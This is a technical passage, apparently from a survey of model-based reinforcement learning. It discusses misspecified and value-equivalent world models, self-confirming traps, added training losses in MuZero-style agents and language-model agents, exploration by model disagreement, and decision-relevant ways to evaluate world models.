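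Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extend the idea of equilibrium to such agents. Their beliefs must be the best available fit to what happens along the path, but need not be correct. Esponda and Pouzo (2021), in *Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes*, apply the idea to a single agent. If $m(s,a)$ is the share of time the agent spends on each state-action pair, the best-fitting parameters $\theta$ minimise

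$$K(m,\theta) = \sum_{s,a} m(s,a) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \ln\frac{p(s' \mid s,a)}{p_\theta(s' \mid s,a)}.$$

In equilibrium, the agent's belief gives weight only to the best-fitting models, every action it takes is optimal given that belief, and $m$ is the long-run distribution that its behaviour produces.

$K$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence that likelihood training reduces when the data come from the agent's own behaviour. An action the agent never takes has zero weight in this average, so, as Esponda and Pouzo remark, the fit doesn't restrict beliefs about its outcome beyond the limits of the model class. If that class contains the true model, the equilibrium is self-confirming.

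An example in the 2021 paper shows how a limited model can mislead an agent about familiar actions. An agent repeats a task and gets a reward of 1 for each success. High effort always succeeds but reduces the reward by, say, 0.3. Low effort has no penalty and succeeds with probability 0.9 after a success but only 0.5 after a failure. The best policy uses high effort after each failure and low effort after each success, for an average reward of 0.882 per attempt.

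The agent's model uses a single success rate for low effort, regardless of what happened before. If the agent always uses low effort, it succeeds 83.3 percent of the time, so the best-fitting rate is 0.833. This is higher than the net reward of 0.7 from high effort, so the agent keeps using low effort and earns 0.833 on average.

Trying high effort at random would not correct the model. If the agent did so 10 percent of the time, it would succeed more often and so face the task more often after a success. The best-fitting success rate for low effort would then rise to 0.844, further from the 0.5 that applies after a failure. Comparing results after successes with results after failures would reveal the problem, but the model cannot represent the difference.

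An agent that values information for its future use may also end up in this kind of equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo show that it does if its behaviour settles down and all the best-fitting models predict the same consequences for the actions it takes. Each of those actions then also looks best to an agent that cares only about the next payoff.

With some misspecified models, the data from each policy instead makes another policy look better, so the agent keeps switching. In an example from the 2014 paper, a seller chooses between prices of 2 and 10, at which average sales are 34 and 2. The seller assumes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but considers only lines too flat to fit both points. With data from the low price, the best-fitting line predicts a revenue of 100 at the high price, so the seller raises the price and earns 20. With data from the high price alone, every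 best-fitting line predicts a revenue of at least 53.6 at the low price, so the seller would lower it again. In the only equilibrium, the seller mixes the two prices, charging the high one 1 time in 36. A network with too little capacity, retrained on recent data, could cause similar switching.

### Leaving one policy out

Value equivalence has a related gap, regardless of the data. Grimm and colleagues require accuracy on every deterministic policy because a model can be accurate on all but one and still be wrong about that one. If it is the only optimal policy, planning may return a worse one.

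The maze has $2^3 = 8$ deterministic policies. Seven of them earn 1 from the first junction, and the model is accurate for all seven. It is inaccurate only for the policy that always turns right, which is the only optimal one.

Proper value equivalence is stricter than this comparison because it requires correct values at every junction, including those a policy never reaches. A policy that turns left at the first junction but would turn right at the third has a value of 3 at the third, where the model gives 0.5, so that policy alone is enough to reject the model. But a loss computed from the agent's own data can't reveal this error unless the data includes records from the third junction.

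A small change to the maze makes the argument work under the strict definition. Suppose turning left earns a reward of 1 at the first junction and nothing at the other two, and the model's only error is to predict that the first right turn leads to a worthless exit. The model then gives seven policies their true values at every junction, because any policy that turns right first and left later also earns nothing from the first junction in the real maze. The model is wrong only about the policy of always turning right, so planning with it yields a reward of 1 instead of 3.

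### Is self-confirming accuracy a design goal?

These similarities suggest the criticism that value equivalence makes self-confirming accuracy a design goal, because it aims for models that are right only about what the agent already does. Neither Grimm and colleagues nor the economists make this claim. The comparison below is an inference from their definitions.

| Criterion | What must be right about actions the current policy takes | What must be right about other actions |
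|---|---|---|
| self-confirming equilibrium | everything the agent observes | only that they don't lead to better policies in the model |
| zero likelihood error on the agent's own data | every next-state distribution | nothing |
| proper value equivalence for the current policy | the policy's values | nothing |
| proper value equivalence for all deterministic policies | the values of all these policies | the values of all these policies |

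The criticism fits common practice fairly well. The bound that connects MuZero's loss to proper value equivalence covers only the policy that produced the data, and Grimm and colleagues accept that enforcing equivalence for all deterministic policies isn't feasible. In one respect, matching the current policy's values is an even weaker requirement than a self-confirming equilibrium. The equilibrium requires correct beliefs about every transition the agent observes, while a value-equivalent model can be wrong about those transitions if the errors cancel in value, as in the model with diagonal moves in Four Rooms. This difference depends on what the agent observes, since an agent that recorded only rewards would have no transitions to check.

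The criticism misdescribes the theory. The theory requires equivalence for all deterministic policies, and Grimm and colleagues treat equivalence for only one as a shortcoming of MuZero's loss. Equivalence for the current policy also doesn't make that policy look best, because the model may overestimate another policy, and the agent will then try it and learn from the result.

Models trained without value-based losses can also lack evidence about other actions. The divergence $K$ ignores untaken actions completely, and the cartpole models that Lambert and colleagues trained for likelihood on the agent's own behaviour became worse at predicting the wider state space. In the pump and original maze examples, an agent would get trapped whether or not its model was trained with a value-based loss.

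The loss can still make a trap harder to escape. In the original maze, with 1 percent random right turns, a model could make a different error and predict that a right turn leaves the agent at the first junction. Every attempt that includes a left turn fits this model's reward predictions, because each right turn gives a reward of 0 and the left turn gives a reward of 1. The value targets fit too, since the remaining reward is 1 at every junction in these attempts. Only the full route exposes the error under this loss. A likelihood loss penalizes the error as soon as the agent turns right once and sees the second junction.

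| Error in the model | Share of attempts that expose it to likelihood and reward training | Share that expose it to reward and value training |
|---|---|---|
| the third right turn pays 0.5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| a right turn leads back to the first junction | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The first error persists under both losses because of missing data. The second persists under reward and value training because that loss does not use the observation that would correct it.

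Correcting the second error alone doesn't reveal that the third right turn earns a reward of 3. But a fixed data set might also contain attempts that began at the third junction and turned right there. A likelihood-trained model could then combine the recorded steps to find the best route, even if no recorded attempt followed the whole route. A model trained on rewards and values could fit the same data and still predict that right turns from the first junction lead to no reward, at least if its value targets are the rewards each attempt earned. Targets that include a search's value for a later state, as MuZero's do in Atari, could reveal the error if the search already assigned the third junction an accurate value.

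The off-path errors measured in trained MuZero models don't show how often such traps occur. Researchers recorded the size of the errors in predicted reward but not their direction, and of the actions its model misjudges, an agent that compares all its options will usually avoid only those the model underestimates.

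## Adding prediction targets and widening the set of policies

In the maze, correcting the model's error about the reward at the end of the right-hand route takes new data, but its prediction that a right turn leads back to the first junction calls for a loss that makes more use of existing data. Researchers have tried to train models to predict more from the data they have, and to make them accurate for more policies and actions.

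### Latent self-prediction

MuZero's loss never compares a predicted latent state with the encoding of the real observation from the same moment. Latent self-prediction adds this comparison. If $z_t^k$ is the latent state predicted after $k$ imagined steps and $z_{t+k}^0$ is the encoding of the real observation at that time, a typical version of the loss is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda^{k-1} \left\| z_t^k - \mathrm{sg}\big(z_{t+k}^0\big) \right\|^2.$$

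The constant $\lambda$, at most 1, gives distant steps less weight. The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, which means that training treats the encoding as a fixed target and moves the prediction towards it.

The encoder produces the target, so training can reduce the prediction error by making the target easier to predict. Suppose the encoder represents a good pump as 0 and a worn pump as $d$. After a good pump runs, the next latent state is 0 with probability 0.8 and $d$ with probability 0.2. The best single prediction is $0.2d$, which leaves an average squared error of $0.16d^2$. Without the stop-gradient, training can reduce this error by shrinking $d$. At $d = 0$ the encoder has collapsed to a constant, so the error is zero but the latent state no longer shows whether the pump is worn.

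The stop-gradient removes the pressure to shrink $d$. With the target fixed, a prediction of $0.2d$ is already the best possible, so on average the loss no longer changes the encoder. But $d = 0$ still gives zero error, so this loss would not correct an encoder that had collapsed for some other reason. The reward loss helps, because running a good pump gives a reward of 10 and running a worn one gives 4, and a constant latent state can't predict both. This protection is weaker where rewards are rare.

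Latent self-prediction doesn't determine what the latent state should contain. On the bridge, an encoder can drop the background colour, or keep it and predict its regular alternation, with no error in either case. This freedom also limits which errors the loss can correct in the maze. If the model wrongly predicts that a right turn takes the agent back to the start, a single right turn reveals the error only if the encoder gives the first two junctions different latent states. The rewards and values in attempts that end with a left turn don't force the encoder to separate the two junctions.

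### EfficientZero and TD-MPC2

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that MuZero's targets carry too little information when data are scarce. Each reward is a single number, often zero, the value targets depend on noisy estimates, and the policy targets come from a search that uses the same imperfect model. An encoded observation supplies at least a few hundred numbers per step. Their program, EfficientZero, extends MuZero Reanalyze with latent self-prediction over five steps.

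After two hours of play per game, EfficientZero reached a mean of 194.3 percent and a median of 109.0 percent of human performance on a standard set of Atari games. Ye and colleagues found the added latent prediction loss critical in most environments with high-dimensional observations and limited data. De Vries and colleagues had earlier seen mixed effects from a similar loss in two simple environments. These results support latent prediction mainly as a source of information when observations are complex and experience is limited.

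The scores reflect two other changes. One uses the current model to correct value targets based on the actions of older policies. The other makes the model predict the sum of the rewards over several steps instead of each reward separately. In Pong, for instance, it is hard to predict the exact frame in which a player will lose a point, but easy to predict that a player who doesn't move will soon lose it. EfficientZero thus requires more accuracy about latent states and less about the timing of rewards.

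TD-MPC2, a planner for simulated robots, uses latent prediction together with reward and value losses. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) leave out reconstruction because observations are hard to predict over long horizons and predicting them accurately doesn't necessarily improve control. To keep training stable, they divide the latent state into groups of numbers and rescale each group so that its numbers are positive and sum to 1. They describe this step as essential. It limits the magnitude of the latent state, although a model that produced the same vector for every observation would still satisfy the constraint.

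TD-MPC2 did better overall than earlier methods across 104 tasks, using the same settings for all of them. Hansen and colleagues also trained one agent with 317 million parameters on 80 tasks. The comparisons with earlier methods are between whole algorithms, so they don't show how much latent prediction contributes. The humanoid experiments by Voelcker and colleagues are more direct evidence, since agents with a similar design failed both without latent prediction and with latent prediction alone.

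According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, TD-MPC2 was still among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control by 2026, but robustness, reliability in deployment and transfer between tasks were open problems.

### Reconstruction and new levels

The Dreamer programs learn a policy from rollouts in a latent model trained with reconstruction. Reconstruction prevents complete collapse, because a constant latent state can't reproduce different pictures. But the usual loss averages the error over all pixels. A ball of 4 pixels in a picture of 4,096 gets only about 0.1 percent of the weight in that average, however much the game depends on it.

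*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) tested adding reconstruction, latent self-prediction and contrastive losses to MuZero. The reconstruction loss included a penalty on the worst pixel to keep the decoder from leaving out small objects. The contrastive loss trains the model to pick out the observation that follows from the current one among unrelated alternatives.

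They trained agents for 30 million frames on 500 levels of each of the 16 games in Procgen, a collection that generates new levels automatically. The scores below are for new levels, on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 the highest:

| Agent | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| model-free Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also trains a MuZero-like model | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
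| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.57 |
| MuZero with the contrastive loss | 0.63 |
| MuZero with latent self-prediction | 0.64 |

Learning a value-based model improved the model-free agent even though the agent didn't plan with it. Each added loss then improved MuZero, and with the contrastive loss it matched the standard version in a third of the frames. The added losses made almost no difference with only 10 training levels but produced large gains with 100 or more, so the extra targets didn't replace varied data.

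To see what the latent states contained, Anand and colleagues trained separate decoders that couldn't influence the model. In the game Chaser, standard MuZero's latent state showed the character's position precisely at the current step but not five steps ahead. With reconstruction added, the latent state still showed it five steps ahead. Position matters in Chaser, so MuZero had lost information it needed. This weakens the practical case for training on rewards and values alone. It doesn't refute value equivalence, which defines an acceptable model but doesn't guarantee that those targets are enough to find one.

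### New tasks

The same losses helped much less when the reward changed. Anand and colleagues trained agents on either 10 or 45 tasks for a simulated robot arm, then tested them on tasks with new reward functions. They measured success immediately and again after another 10 million steps of training on the new tasks:

| Agent | Immediately, 10 training tasks | Immediately, 45 training tasks | After further training, 10 tasks | After further training, 45 tasks |
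|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 6.8% | 10.8% | 80.1% | 78.1% |
| MuZero | 26.5% | 17.7% | 94.1% | 76.7% |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 25.0% | 18.5% | 97.5% | 81.7% |

Reconstruction made little difference to immediate success. The final figures were higher with reconstruction, but the researchers found no benefit when they added up performance over the whole period of further training.

They suggest several reasons. The data came from agents pursuing the training tasks, so the model may not have learned enough about the rest of the environment. Training on rewards may also have made it over-represent features that mattered only for the old tasks. Even an agent with a perfect model of movement has to discover what the new task rewards. The experiment can't separate these causes, but it shows that adding reconstruction to a value-based loss isn't enough for transfer.

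Limited data remain a problem under any of these losses. Each latent coordinate the model must predict acts like another function in value equivalence, and adding functions doesn't constrain predictions about actions missing from the data.

### Past policies in MuZero's loss

Grimm and colleagues tried to cover more policies by changing MuZero's loss. They periodically stored the agent's parameters, which gave them a set of past policies and estimates of those policies' values. They then added another value loss that trained the model to predict these stored value functions in addition to the current one.

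The recorded rewards came from the current policy, so the targets for a stored policy needed a correction. V-trace made this correction by weighting each recorded action by its probability under the stored policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. A cap kept the weights from becoming very large.

The cap makes the method more stable but can change which policy the target describes. Suppose the stored policy repairs a worn pump 90 percent of the time and the current policy 1 percent of the time. The ratio for repair is then 90. With a cap of 1, a common choice, V-trace in effect evaluates a policy that repairs the pump only about 9 percent of the time.

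In tests on 57 Atari games with 500 million frames, the change produced what Grimm and colleagues call a small but significant improvement in the median score. The versions of MuZero they compared learned only from current play, not from a store of old games. They note that such a store may already provide some of the same benefit, so standard MuZero could gain less.

Past policies are also unrepresentative of the policies that planning needs to evaluate. He et al. found that early MuZero models were inaccurate for later, better policies, which no archive could have contained at that point in training. In the maze, storing a hundred earlier policies that all turn left would add no information about the third junction.

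### Exploration driven by disagreement

An agent can collect the missing data deliberately. One method trains several models on the same data from different random starting parameters. Their predictions should be similar where data are plentiful but often differ where data are scarce. The agent receives a bonus for trying actions for which the predictions differ.

Disagreement among models has an advantage over prediction error as a sign of missing knowledge. A good pump wears out at random, so even a perfect model can't predict each outcome, and a bonus for error would keep rewarding the agent for watching pumps run. A bonus for disagreement would disappear, because well-trained models all assign wear the same probability, 0.2.

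For $M$ models, let $\hat o_i$ be the observation that model $i$ predicts after an action and $\hat v_i$ the value of the situation it predicts. Two possible bonuses are

$$D_o = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \|\hat o_i - \bar o\|^2, \qquad D_v = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} (\hat v_i - \bar v)^2,$$

where $\bar o$ and $\bar v$ are the averages over the models. Suppose two models agree that repair returns a worn pump to the good state but disagree about its new colour. $D_o$ may be large, but $D_v$ is zero. If one model instead predicts a good pump and the other a worn pump that looks nearly the same, $D_o$ is small. With the values for always running the pump, 61.4 and 40, $D_v$ is about 114.

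An agent that explores where predictions of observations disagree can waste time on irrelevant novelty, but it collects data that may be useful if the reward changes. Exploring where value estimates disagree keeps the agent focused on the current task, but those estimates may be wrong. For example, an agent that hasn't yet learned that worn pumps are worth less has no value-based reason to find out whether repair works.

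Value-equivalent models can differ in their predictions of observations or next states without affecting value. If the loss doesn't penalise these differences, more data may not remove them, and a bonus based on them may never fade. For these models, $D_v$ is a better measure of what they have yet to learn about the task.

Neither measure detects an error that all the models share. If every model predicts 0.5 for the third right turn, there is no disagreement to reward. If their predictions range from 0.2 to 0.8, a bonus for disagreement can lead the agent to try that turn. A rule that explores only when the models disagree about the best action can't, because turning left is the best action according to every model.

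Anand and colleagues suggest that exploration before task training might help with the poor transfer they observed. They cite work by Sekar and colleagues in which an agent explored before it was given a task, although that agent needed the reward function at test time.

### Training targets based on an agent's questions

Researchers have recently taken up the same choice of targets for agents built on language models. These agents often act in text environments, where a world model can be a language model that predicts the next message from the environment. Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, argue that the next message may leave out what the agent needs to know before choosing an action. Their alternative, Agent-Authored World Modeling, creates training targets as follows:

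1. At each recorded state, the policy writes three beliefs about how the environment works and three open questions whose answers could affect its next action.
2. A search program retrieves relevant transitions from other recorded attempts.
3. A larger language model uses this evidence to correct the beliefs, answer the questions where possible and write a short account of the relevant dynamics.
4. The policy trains on that account, then on demonstrations, and finally by reinforcement learning.

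The researchers tested policies with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The baselines had the same demonstrations and reinforcement learning, but either no world-model training or training on the next observation (in WebShop, a summary of it). The figures are success rates averaged over three runs:

| World-model training | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
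|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 74.0% | 59.4% | 84.6% | 70.6% |
| next observation | 76.8% | 67.2% | 86.7% | 73.2% |
| agent-authored | 83.1% | 73.4% | 90.1% | 76.6% |

The choice of target made a larger difference before reinforcement learning. The smaller policy succeeded on 12.0 percent of ALFWorld tasks without world-model training, 3.1 percent after learning to predict observations, and 24.7 percent with the agent-authored targets.

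These results favour targets related to decisions, but the targets being compared also came from different sources. On ALFWorld, the baseline learned from raw observations, while a 30-billion-parameter model wrote the agent-authored targets, so some of the gain may come from that model's knowledge. Cai and colleagues report that the policy's questions and the retrieved evidence each contributed to the result.

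A policy's questions leave out any possibility it fails to consider. The method reduces this problem by checking the policy's stated beliefs as well as its questions, and by giving the larger model the results of three additional actions from the same state, whether or not the policy's questions covered them. However, the main trajectories all come from successful attempts, and the extra actions go only one step beyond them. In the maze, if an agent's records all start with a left turn, the extra actions would reveal the second junction but not the reward two turns later.

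### Judging actions not taken

In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a world model predicts the next observation after each of several possible actions. A value function, called the critic, then estimates how likely the current policy is to succeed from each resulting situation.

In an initial experiment on 274 ALFWorld games, a fixed policy proposed four actions at every step, with duplicates allowed. The researchers compared several ways of choosing among them:

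| Rule for choosing the action | Success rate |
|---|---|
| take a single sample | 54.4% |
| take the most common of the four | 56.9% |
| critic's value, with predictions from an untrained world model | 61.7% |
| critic's value, with predictions from a trained world model | 66.4% |
| critic's value, with true outcomes | 70.4% |

The "untrained" model is an ordinary language model with no training on these games. Its gain over the majority vote was about half the trained model's.

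The difference between 66.4 percent success with predicted outcomes and 70.4 percent with true outcomes may come from the list of available actions rather than from inaccurate predictions. True outcomes included an updated list, while predicted outcomes kept the old one. When Gao and colleagues gave the critic true observations with the old list, success was 65.3 percent, about the same as with predictions. The trained model's predictions were almost always exact when the result followed from what the agent had already seen, but it predicted only 26 percent of observations exactly when they revealed new objects.

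The model had unusually good evidence about actions the policy didn't take, because 44 percent of its 48,000 one-step training transitions came from trying proposed actions that the policy hadn't chosen. The result shows how useful predictions can be with such data, but it doesn't show that a model can learn about other actions from the policy's normal behaviour alone.

The full method, WM-PPO, adds the comparisons to PPO, a standard algorithm for training policies. It trains its world model only on actions carried out during complete attempts and doesn't use the extra one-step trials. To make those attempts more varied, it returns to a random step in each main attempt and tries to continue with a different action, three times per task. The outcomes also determine how much weight the critic's comparisons get in later training. After training, the policy acts without the world model.

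| Training method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, similar number of new steps | 63.5% | 39.3% |
| PPO, more new steps | 83.1% | 43.8% |
| WM-PPO | 87.5% | 52.9% |

ScienceWorld is a text simulation of elementary science tasks. PPO with the larger budget is also a relevant baseline, because WM-PPO uses the environment about as much in total once the old steps it replays to reach its branching points are counted. WM-PPO's advantage is clearer on ScienceWorld than on ALFWorld, because the best PPO variant without a world model reached 46.5 percent on ScienceWorld and 87.2 percent on ALFWorld. WM-PPO also used 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours as PPO with the smaller budget.

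Gao and colleagues ran a control that comes close to directly testing the effect of predicting more than value. They replaced the world model with a network that learned each action's value directly from final results, and tested it against a version of WM-PPO that used the comparisons only to train the policy. In ScienceWorld cases where the estimates differed most and the real outcomes differed too, the world-model version preferred the successful action 85 percent of the time, versus 76 percent for direct value prediction. Its average success was also higher, by 4.0 points on ALFWorld and 1.1 on ScienceWorld, but results varied enough between runs that these differences are weak evidence.

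Another control shows the risk of letting a policy choose its own targets without checking them. When the researchers trained a policy to favour the most common of its four proposed actions, its success rate on ALFWorld fell from 27.0 percent at the start of training to 17.2 percent. WM-PPO avoids this by using real outcomes, but it still compares only actions that the policy proposes. An action with a probability of 1 percent has about a 4 percent chance of appearing among four samples. Even with up to eight attempts, the ALFWorld policy found a different action for only 40 to 61 percent of the branches.

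Proposing the neglected action may not be enough either. Suppose the maze agent's policy turns right 1 percent of the time, and WM-PPO compares both turns at the first junction. The world model can correctly predict that a right turn leads to the second junction, but the critic values that junction under the current policy, which will almost certainly turn left there and earn 1. Turning right therefore looks about as good as turning left, and the comparison gives the agent almost no reason to try the full route.

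## How to test whether a model is accurate where decisions depend on it

Researchers most often report average prediction error and the return of the current policy. The maze agent's error would not show up in either figure, because the agent never takes the route its model misjudges.

Average prediction error also counts details that don't affect the decision. Lambert and colleagues found that likelihood only weakly predicted reward, and recent visual models show the same pattern. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) compared successful and failed plans on the block-pushing task PushT in four settings, ranging from the training data to random behaviour with changed colours, sizes and shapes. Prediction error was higher in less familiar settings, but in every setting the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped.

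### A gridworld with known relevance

In *Not All Errors Matter*, Linhao Wang, Yiyan Fan and Dongjin Huang built a small world in which they knew which details affect decisions. On an 8 × 8 grid, an agent has to pick up a key, open the only door in a wall and reach a goal within 60 steps. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six of them affect the agent's decisions: the coordinates of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six are a colour that stays fixed during each attempt, a bit that flips at every step, and the coordinates of two distractor objects that move at random.

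To measure a model's error, the researchers let it predict $H = 10$ steps from a real starting state, using the same actions as the environment. If $s_{t,j}$ is the true value of number $j$ after $t$ steps and $\hat s_{t,j}$ is the predicted value, the decision-relevant prediction error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j\,\big(\hat s_{t,j} - s_{t,j}\big)^2\right].$$

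The weights $w_j$ sum to 1 and are zero for the irrelevant numbers. Giving all twelve numbers a weight of 1/12 yields the total error. The researchers derived graded weights from the optimal value function, setting each by how much the value changes when only that number changes. Equal weights of 1/6 for the relevant numbers worked as well as the graded ones, so in this world it was enough to know which numbers matter.

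They made 48 models by adding noise to the true transitions, with separate noise levels for relevant and irrelevant numbers, and trained seven neural networks. The planner for the 48 noisy models tries all 256 sequences of four moves and scores the resulting states with the exact optimal values. It then takes the first move of the best sequence and plans again. Four of the noisy models show the pattern:

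| Added noise | Total error | Relevant error | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| moderate, on irrelevant numbers | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| mainly on relevant numbers | 0.152 | 0.234 | 37% |
| heavy, on irrelevant numbers | 1.864 | 0 | 97% |

The total errors of the second and third models differ by less than 1 percent. The last model has about twelve times the total error of the third and still succeeds 97 percent of the time. Across all 55 models, the rank correlation with planning success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for relevant error. A correlation of −1 would mean that a lower error always went with a higher success rate.

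Part of this result follows from the design, because the planner reads only the relevant numbers and noise in the others can't change its moves. The experiment is more informative about how much error in the relevant numbers a planner can tolerate. Success stayed at 97 percent with noise of up to 0.1 grid cells per step, then fell to 85 percent at 0.2 and 37 percent at 0.35. The planner rounds positions to the nearest cell, which removes small errors, but the noise accumulates over the imagined steps, so it reduced success more in deeper searches.

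A value-based measure performed equally well on the 48 noisy models. It averages the squared difference between the optimal values of the predicted and true states, which is close to what a value-aware loss measures. But it requires the optimal value function, which is rarely available outside small problems.

### Changed tasks and rare events

Which details are relevant depends on the task. In a second task, the colour determines which of two squares is the goal, and the other square becomes a hazard. Wang, Fan and Huang compared a model with noise on the colour and a model with the same amount of noise on the flipping bit. Their total errors were 0.310 and 0.333. Both succeeded 97 percent of the time on the first task. On the second, the model with the noisy colour dropped to 82 percent, while the other stayed at 97 percent.

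The models' success rates went from a tie to a gap, although the researchers describe this as a reversal of rankings. On the new task, the model with the lower total error did worse. Relevant error, weighted for the new task, correctly identified the failing model.

Averages can also hide an error about a rare event that decides the outcome. One network learned from 12,000 random moves, in which the agent seldom picked up the key. Its predictions of whether the agent was carrying the key had an average squared error of 0.070, slightly lower than the 0.080 of a network trained on more balanced data. But at pickup, when the correct value was 1, the first network predicted 0.19. The planner treats anything below 0.5 as not carrying the key, so no imagined path led through the door and the agent never reached the goal. Measuring the error separately at pickups would reveal this error.

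Among the seven trained networks in the main comparison, relevant error predicted success no better than total error did. For both measures, higher error was correlated with a higher success rate (0.43). The network trained only on the six relevant numbers had the lowest relevant error, 0.011, but succeeded 4 percent of the time, because its rollouts drifted away from its training data. Seven networks are too few for a reliable correlation, but they are the only models in the comparison whose errors came from training. Almost all the evidence for relevant error therefore comes from models with artificial noise.

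The measure also requires knowing in advance which numbers matter. Wang, Fan and Huang tried to estimate the weights by computing values in a learned model and checking how much each number affected those values. Their estimates put 39 to 42 percent of the weight on irrelevant numbers, and the resulting measure predicted success no better than total error. Adding just the colour by mistake to the list of relevant numbers weakened the correlation among the 48 noisy models from −0.98 to −0.45.

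The world is also far simpler than a camera image. The artificial noise is the same for every action, so the 48 noisy models can't show whether the measure would detect a model that is accurate about familiar actions but wrong about neglected ones.

### Comparing the actions a planner considers

When nobody can list the relevant details, researchers can test whether a model ranks actions correctly. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) saved 128 action sequences from the last round of a planner's search in each state and ran them all in a simulator. Every model then chose from the same candidates, so differences in search could not affect the comparison.

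For candidate $k$, let $\hat c_k$ be the cost according to the model, measured as the squared latent distance between the predicted outcome and the goal. Let $c_k$ be the same cost computed from the real outcome. Adding a constant to every predicted cost, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change which candidate is cheapest. The decision-relevant residual is the largest error that remains after the best adjustment of this kind:

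$$\mathrm{DRR} = \inf_{a>0,\,b}\ \max_k \left|a\,\hat c_k + b - c_k\right|.$$

The candidate that the model selects has a true cost at most 2 DRR above that of the best candidate. This is because the model's adjusted cost for the selected candidate is no higher than its adjusted cost for the best one, and each of these adjusted costs differs from the true cost by at most DRR.

Suppose three candidates have true costs of 1, 2 and 3. A model that predicts 11, 12 and 13 is off by 10 every time, but its residual is zero and it chooses correctly. A model that predicts 2, 1.9 and 3 has much smaller errors but chooses the second candidate, which costs 1 more than the best. This model's residual is about 0.55, so the bound allows a loss of up to 1.09.

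Lu and colleagues continued training existing models in 18 combinations of model, task and training method. Improvements in the choice of action had a rank correlation of 0.82 with reductions in a root-mean-square version of the residual, and 0.61 with reductions in squared prediction error. In two of the combinations, training cut prediction error by 23 percent. In the first, on PushT, it also cut the residual by 19 percent and closed 57 percent of the gap between the original model's choices and those made with true outcomes. In the second, on a task with a cube, the residual fell by 3 percent and the model's choices did not detectably improve.

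The 18 combinations cover only six pairs of model and task, so they are not independent tests. The researchers' preregistered hypothesis concerned a different measure, the share of candidate pairs that a model orders correctly, which had a correlation of 0.73. The main limitation for finding traps is that the candidates come from the planner. An action that the model wrongly dismisses early in the search may never reach the final 128, so evaluators would have to add such actions themselves.

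### Declaring what the model is for

Evaluators can't test every action, policy and reward, so they have to choose which to test based on the model's purpose. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers declare this purpose in a "decision contract". The contract specifies the tasks, the kinds of policy, the available actions, how far ahead the model must predict, and how the model will be used, such as for planning or comparing policies. It also lists the outcomes that count, such as object positions, contacts or success.

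The proposal applies value equivalence to evaluation by defining a model's accuracy only for particular policies and value functions. The contract does not list value functions separately, but the declared policies and the rewards of the declared tasks determine which ones matter.

Yu and colleagues recommend testing policies from four sources: the policies that produced the data, fixed policies of different strengths, policies that lead away from the data, and policies obtained by optimising inside the model. For $n$ fixed policies, the average value error is

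$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|J_{\hat M}(\pi_i) - J_M(\pi_i)\right|.$$

One paper proposes measuring the exploitability gap, $J_{\hat M}(\hat\pi) - J_M(\hat\pi)$, for a policy $\hat\pi$ that an optimiser found using the model. A large positive gap means that the policy does much better in the model than in reality. The paper's survey of roughly forty papers on using world models for decisions found essentially none that reported this gap, though it did not check every appendix.

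The right way to test a generative video simulator depends heavily on its declared use. If it is only meant to produce footage, realism and plausible physics are suitable tests. If it is meant to evaluate robot policies, it also has to show the correct consequences of each command. Yu and colleagues imagine a simulator with excellent video scores that shows nearly the same smooth grasp whatever command the gripper receives. Comparing its output for several commands from the same starting point would reveal this failure.

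The declared-use approach can be applied to the video model that Quevedo and colleagues tested, which is used to estimate the success rates of robot policies. From their figures, the average value error over four policies is 0.25. The model orders five of the six pairs of policies correctly, or 83 percent, which is above the 75 percent threshold that Yu and colleagues suggest as an illustration. But the pair in the wrong order contains the best policy, so deploying the policy with the highest predicted success would give a success rate of 0.09 instead of 0.67. If the declared use is choosing one policy, the evaluation should therefore report the loss from that choice as well as the ranking score.

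Such tests are hard to run on real robots because engineers can't return the world to exactly the same state. Yu and colleagues suggest at least comparing a few actions from closely matched starting positions, testing three to five policies of clearly different strength, and executing the plans that the model rates highest. When a model learns from human videos, another program often has to infer the actions, and the test then measures the model and that program together.

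### Benchmarks from 2026

Benchmarks have begun to report prediction and decision quality separately. *WorldArena* (2026) scores 14 models on 16 measures of video quality. It also tests how useful the models are for generating training data, evaluating policies and planning actions. It finds that high visual quality does not necessarily make a model useful for these tasks. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) adds touch data, real robots and policy training inside the model.

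The survey *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) proposes reporting the difference between the quality of a model's output and a robot's success when acting on that output. This would show any mismatch, but video quality and task success have no common unit, so the size of the difference depends on how evaluators scale the two scores.

Other tests are meant to find the cause of a failure. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) replaces the learned model with the real simulator on sixteen robot tasks, which separates prediction errors from other planning problems. *VIScore* (2026) measures the encoder, the predictor and the planner separately and checks the results against planning success.

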